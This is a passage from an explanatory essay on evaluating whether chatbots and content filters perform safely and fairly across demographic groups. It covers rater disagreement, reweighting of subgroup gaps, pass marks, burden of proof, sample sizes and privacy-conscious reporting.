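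The best solution is to report the failure rate under several labels. The evaluator should choose the main label in advance, based on the harm being tested, because anyone who chooses after seeing the results can pick the most flattering one. If one chatbot is safer than another under every label, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice between them. If the ranking depends on the label, the report should explain which raters would prefer which chatbot. Publishing each group's counts for every response lets readers apply a different rule for deciding which responses are unsafe.

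An evaluator who compares how a system treats two groups must also judge the responses about both by the same standard. Suppose raters from group A call 12% of the responses about their own group unsafe and 8% of those about group B. Raters from group B are more lenient and call 9% and 5% unsafe. Both sets of raters find a gap of 4 points. If each group judged only the responses about itself, the figures would be 12% and 5%, and the gap would appear to be 7 points.

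### Language models as substitute raters

Recruiting enough people from every group is expensive, so Rastogi and colleagues tested whether a small version of Google's Gemma model could answer on behalf of the missing ones. The model's scores correlated far too weakly with the groups' real scores to replace human raters. The correlation was about 0.23 when the prompt described the demographic group and 0.02 when it didn't. Adding examples of real ratings made no consistent difference.

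Saakyan and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, predict the verdicts of raters from different cultural quadrants. On two datasets, the models did better than a baseline that called everything unsafe. They didn't consistently beat that baseline on the third, the only dataset with ratings from all four quadrants.

Models were somewhat more useful for deciding which items to send to a diverse panel. A fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 0.72 at distinguishing culturally sensitive items from items everyone considered safe. Calling every item sensitive would have scored about 0.67, so the gain was small. The test also used equal numbers of each. Sensitive items are much rarer in practice, which would make false alarms a bigger problem.

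A model predicts a rater's scores better when it has seen that person's other scores. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a rater's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict that rater's scores for 50 others. Its predictions were off by an average of 20 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25 when it saw only the average scores of all raters. This could help an evaluator extend a panel's judgements to new prompts, but not to a group that has no raters on the panel.

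The choice of model would also affect the labels. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models judge responses about drugs and weapons, each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the cases. Newer and larger models may imitate human raters better, but to find out, an evaluator would still have to recruit some members of each group and compare their labels with the models' labels.

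## Interpreting a difference and setting a pass mark

Even when raters agree about which responses are unsafe, two groups' failure rates don't by themselves show whether a system treats the groups fairly, whether those rates differ or are equal. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best predictions anyone could make from the available information will usually be more accurate for some groups than for others if the groups' circumstances differ.

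### Gaps that better training can't remove

Suppose a filter gives every message either a 10% or a 90% chance of being a threat, and both figures are exactly right for every group of users. It blocks the messages that score 90%, which make up half of those sent to journalists and a tenth of those sent to other users.

Of every 100 messages to journalists, 50 are threats, and the filter catches 45 of them (90%). Of every 100 messages to other users, 18 are threats, and it catches 9 (50%). It also wrongly blocks 10% of harmless messages to journalists and about 1% of those to others. To equalise the catch rates while still using the scores, the developer would have to treat messages with the same score differently depending on the intended recipient.

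Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four simple ways in which groups can differ. The table applies them to a threat filter.

| Name | Difference between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of cases | One group receives more messages about weapons |
| Outcome shift | What the same case means | "I know where you live" is more often a threat to a journalist |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | One group receives more threats, worded like everyone else's |
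| Presentation shift | How the outcome looks | One group's threats use different slang |

In none of these situations do the best possible predictions guarantee equal performance.

### A filter that misses coded threats

Another filter catches 95% of explicit threats and 60% of coded ones, such as a photograph of the recipient's front door. These rates are the same for everyone. But 80% of the threats sent to group A are explicit, compared with 40% of those sent to group B. The filter's overall catch rates are therefore:

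- Group A: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%
- Group B: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%

Pfohl and colleagues look for the source of such a gap with a controlled comparison. They reweight the whole population's results to match one group's mix of cases, then subtract the reweighted result from the group's own. If 40% of all threats were explicit, the filter's overall catch rate would be 74%, the same as for group B. The remaining difference is zero, so the mix of threats explains the entire gap.

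Group B is still less protected, because the filter lets through 26% of the threats against its members, compared with 12% of those against group A.

| Question | Figure |
|---|---|
| How well does the filter protect group B? | It catches 74% of threats |
| Does it catch the same kind of threat less often for group B? | No, the gap after reweighting is zero |
| What should the developer improve? | The 60% catch rate for coded threats |

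If the developer raised the catch rate for coded threats to 80%, the filter would catch 92% of threats against group A and 86% of those against group B. The gap would fall from 14 percentage points to 6, and the filter would need no data on who belongs to which group.

Equal overall results can also hide a difference. Suppose the filter caught only 80% of explicit threats and 50% of coded ones against group A, with no change for group B. It would then catch 74% of threats against each group, even though it caught a smaller share of both kinds for group A.

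### What a controlled comparison can't settle

The filter may miss coded threats because they are hard to recognise, or because the developer collected too few examples of them. Reweighting removes the gap in either case. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that even a very poor model can show no difference after reweighting. An evaluator who relied only on the reweighted result might excuse a problem that the developer could have fixed.

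The result also depends on what the analysis controls for. *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models* (2023), an earlier version of the study, warns that an unsuitable choice can produce misleading results and that choosing well takes knowledge of the subject.

Car insurance shows how contentious this choice can be. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, analysed the premiums that 34 Illinois insurers quoted for the same imaginary driver in different zip codes. The average was $482 a year where at least half the residents were not white and $356 elsewhere. After controlling for the average cost of claims and for whether the area was in Chicago, they still found a gap of $34 to $158, depending on the insurer. The industry had objected to an earlier analysis of the same data, arguing that average claims are a poor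 substitute for each insurer's own estimate of risk, and a statistical test can't settle which measure of risk is legitimate.

Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to account for other factors. An evaluator can use cases that reflect real use, hold a factor constant, or test a range of its values for every group. Holding a factor constant can hide the problem. Poor lighting, for example, impairs face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light would miss that gap. Likewise, the filter would appear to protect both groups equally well in a test with only explicit threats. Barocas and colleagues consider testing a range of values the most conclusive method, but it takes more data.

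### Tests on simulated and census data

Pfohl and colleagues tested controlled comparisons on simulated data, where they knew how the groups differed. For each kind of difference, they generated 70,000 cases, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. Controlling for the features of each case removed the gap in average prediction error under covariate shift, but generally not under the other kinds of difference. Controlling for the true outcome removed it only under label shift, and only if the model wasn't given each person's group. A gap that remains after reweighting may therefore mean only that the evaluator controlled for the wrong variables.

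Controlling for features also removed the gap, whatever the gap's real cause, when the two groups' features hardly overlapped. This is because reweighting compares a group with itself when the other group has nobody comparable.

The researchers then used Californian census survey data to predict whether about 950,000 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and whether about 729,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. The share earning over $50,000 ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of White people. Recorded characteristics such as education and occupation explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, so the other characteristics didn't capture everything relevant.

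The income model also gave inaccurate probabilities for a merged group called "Other", which combined Native Americans, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Adding race and ethnicity to the model didn't fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have had too little data on the group. The group's gap was probably at least partly avoidable, unlike the gaps in their theoretical analysis.

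### How cases get into the data

The test cases may not represent the threats people actually receive. Suppose an evaluator tests the filter on threats that users have reported. Members of group A report explicit and coded threats at the same rate, but members of group B report 90% of explicit threats and only 15% of coded ones. Of every 100 threats against group B, the test set includes 36 explicit and nine coded, so 80% of group B's test cases are explicit. The filter's measured catch rate is then 88% for both groups, and the test misses the real gap of 14 points.

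An evaluator who knew the true mix of threats could correct this by reweighting, but the reports alone don't show that mix. The bias is worse if people can report only the threats that reach them, because the test set then contains none of the threats the filter blocked.

Pfohl and colleagues also simulated this problem. In one version, positive cases had a 50% chance of entering the training data in one group and 25% in the other, while negative cases had an 80% chance in both. In the full population, the models' probabilities were wrong in different ways for the two groups. When selection depended only on the features of a case, models given each person's group remained calibrated. Evaluators therefore need to find out how people and cases entered the data before they interpret a gap or the lack of one.

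### Equal performance or good enough performance

An evaluator who knows the cause of a gap still needs a standard for deciding whether the system is acceptable. An equality standard requires similar performance for every group, while a sufficiency standard requires performance above a fixed minimum for every group. The table shows the result of applying both to three versions of the threat filter.

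| Filter | Group A | Group B | Gap of at most 5 points | At least 80% for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 74% | Fail | Fail |
| Made worse for group A | 74% | 74% | Pass | Fail |
| Better at coded threats | 92% | 86% | Fail | Pass |

The second filter passes the equality test although it leaves group A less safe and does nothing for group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, and argue that common methods for making systems fairer often cause it. They propose setting a minimum for every group instead. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets developers set such minimums. In its example, a model must find at least 70% of the true cases in each group.

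*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that setting a minimum still leaves open what to measure. A filter that blocked every message would catch 100% of threats, so the developer also needs a minimum for the share of harmless messages that get through. Someone must justify both numbers, since a low minimum can make a dangerous system look acceptable. Any minimum also allows inequality above it. A filter that caught 99.9% of threats against group A and 95% of those against group B would meet a 95% minimum, but the share of threats it missed would be 50 times as large for group B as for group A.

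Sufficiency is the better pass mark for a safety evaluation, because people need protection from the harm whether or not others are equally exposed to it. The gap between groups' scores still belongs in the report, since discrimination law compares groups and a large gap suggests that the developer could do better for the group with the lower score.

### Who has to prove what

An evaluator who has chosen a minimum must also decide what to do when the data are inconclusive. Himmelreich and colleagues compare two rules. Their "optimist" presumes that the system is good enough for every group until the data show otherwise. Their "pessimist" presumes that it isn't until the data show that it is. Both use these limits, where *m* is the share of safe answers and *n* is the number of cases:

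*m* ± 1.64 × √(*m* × (1 − *m*) ÷ *n*)

The multiplier is 1.64 instead of the usual 1.96 because each rule uses only one of the two limits. The optimist fails the system if any group's upper limit is below the pass mark. The pessimist passes it only if every group's lower limit is above the pass mark.

Suppose the pass mark is 95% and a chatbot gives a group 54 safe answers out of 60, or 90%. The confidence limits are 83.6% and 96.4%. The chatbot passes if the evaluator has to prove failure, because the upper limit is above 95%, but it fails if the developer has to prove safety, because the lower limit is below 95%.

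Himmelreich and colleagues also turn the rules into scores by finding the highest pass mark a system could meet under each one. In a heart-disease dataset, their models were right for 91.6% of the 103 women over 54. The optimist's rule gave a score of 96.1%, and the pessimist's gave 87.1%.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares this choice to a legal presumption and applies the comparison to New York's hiring law. The city requires enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but doesn't specify what the auditor should presume. If auditors presume that an employer complies, the employer gains by releasing as little data as possible. Such an audit also can't produce statistically significant proof of compliance, because a test can only reject its starting presumption.

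Evaluators can apply either presumption to gaps as well as minimums. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) flags a group only if there is strong evidence that its gap exceeds a stated tolerance. This avoids flagging trivial gaps in large samples, but a group without a flag hasn't been shown to be within the tolerance. Huang and Hooker instead make the company prove that the gap is small enough, and they allow three verdicts:

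- **Pass:** the whole confidence interval is within the tolerance.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is outside it.
- **Insufficient information:** the interval includes values on both sides.

The chatbot with 54 safe answers out of 60 belongs in the third category. Putting it there is more honest than choosing either of the other two, but someone still has to decide whether people can use the chatbot in the meantime. When the potential harm is serious, the answer should usually be no, at least for uses that would expose the group in question to that harm.

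### Small groups and incentives

Himmelreich and colleagues say a rule must not set a lower standard for small groups. Both of their rules formally meet this requirement, because the pass mark is the same for everyone and, unlike in Kearns and colleagues' measure, a group's share of the population doesn't matter. But the optimist's rule protects small groups much less than large ones. With two failures in ten cases, the chatbot passes because the upper limit is above 100%, but with 120 failures in 600 cases, the same failure rate, it clearly fails.

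They also require that a rule not reward anyone for collecting less data, which the optimist's rule can do. If the developer tested 600 cases instead of 60 and the chatbot again gave 90% safe answers, the upper limit would fall from 96.4% to 92.0%, and the chatbot would fail. Under the pessimist's rule, more data help a good system. A chatbot with 58 safe answers out of 60 can't pass, because its lower limit is 92.9%, but one with 582 out of 600 can, because its lower limit is 95.9%.

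Himmelreich and colleagues tested whether the optimist's rule discourages data collection in practice by training models on 18 datasets. They used from 10% to 100% of the data from the group that determined each score. Both scores tended to rise as they added data, so they concluded that the optimist's rule created no perverse incentive in these datasets.

This is weak reassurance for a safety evaluation because the extra data went into training, which can improve a model. Extra test cases only measure how good a finished model is. The researchers also measured accuracy partly on cases the models had trained on, which they acknowledge isn't ideal.

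Under the pessimist's rule, a system passes only if every group passes, so a developer may be tempted to improve the result by leaving a small group off the list. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the list, or at least approve every omission.

### The cost of proving safety for everyone

Under the formula for the limits, a group would pass after a single safe answer, so a group with no failures needs the zero-failure calculation used earlier for AdvBench. That calculation requires 59 cases with no failures to show that at least 95% of answers are safe. Testing all 2,592 combined groups in Himmelreich and colleagues' European example would therefore take about 153,000 cases.

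Real systems sometimes fail, so proving that they meet a pass mark takes more cases. If 97% of a chatbot's answers are safe, testers need about 630 cases per group, or 1.6 million for all 2,592 groups, to have an 80% chance of proving for each group that the rate is above 95%. Even then, the chatbot would almost certainly fail overall, because every group has to pass. With just 20 groups, the chance that all of them pass is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

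Tiny groups can also make the overall score meaningless. In one of Himmelreich and colleagues' datasets, a group with a single member determined the pessimist's score of −11%.

A workable compromise is to require proof only for the groups that the evaluator shortlisted in advance. Evaluators can monitor the remaining groups for signs of failure and report them as unproven. If one of these groups faces a serious risk, the developer can write more test prompts for it or restrict the system's use until there is enough evidence.

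### What to publish

A report should give the number of failures and cases for each group, with a confidence interval. It should use failure rates instead of percentages of safe answers, because readers hardly notice differences between numbers close to 100%. NIST has observed this with face-recognition results. The table shows how part of a report might look for an invented chatbot that is allowed to fail in at most 5% of cases.

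| Group | Failures | Failure rate (95% interval) | Planned in advance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 12 of 600 | 2% (1.1% to 3.5%) | Yes | Pass |
| Teenagers | 60 of 600 | 10% (7.8% to 12.7%) | Yes | Fail |
| Older dialect writers | 6 of 60 | 10% (4.7% to 20.1%) | No, found by a search | Unproven, retest |
| Teenage dialect writers | Withheld | Withheld | Yes | Unproven, too few people |

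The report should list groups with withheld results, as in the last row, and any groups the evaluator considered but didn't test. For each untested group, it should give the reason, such as missing labels, cost or objections from the people concerned. It should also state who chose the groups and the pass mark, who had the burden of proof, and when they made those decisions. Huang and Hooker require evaluators to make all such choices before they examine the data.

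If the evaluator reweights the results, the report needs the actual and reweighted figures, the factor used, and the reason for choosing it. A developer who published only the reweighted figures for the threat filter could truthfully report no gap, and group B would not learn that more threats were getting through.

Detailed results from real users can expose individuals. If a school reports that both of its transgender pupils discussed self-harm with a chatbot, classmates may know who they are. Even if the school withholds that row, readers may be able to recover it by subtraction. If a report lists 60 pupils in total and 57 in the other groups, the missing group has three. To prevent this, the school can also withhold a second group's figures or round the totals. It should also check the figures against earlier reports and overlapping groups, because the difference between two published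 numbers can identify one person.

Releasing the underlying data involves a similar conflict. The news organisation ProPublica published the data and code for its evaluation of COMPAS, which allowed other researchers to challenge its conclusions. Buolamwini and Gebru tried to prevent misuse by releasing their set of portraits only for non-commercial research, but companies then had to build their own sets to test their products. When figures for small groups of real users are withheld, an independent auditor can examine them in confidence and state publicly whether any suggest a serious failure.
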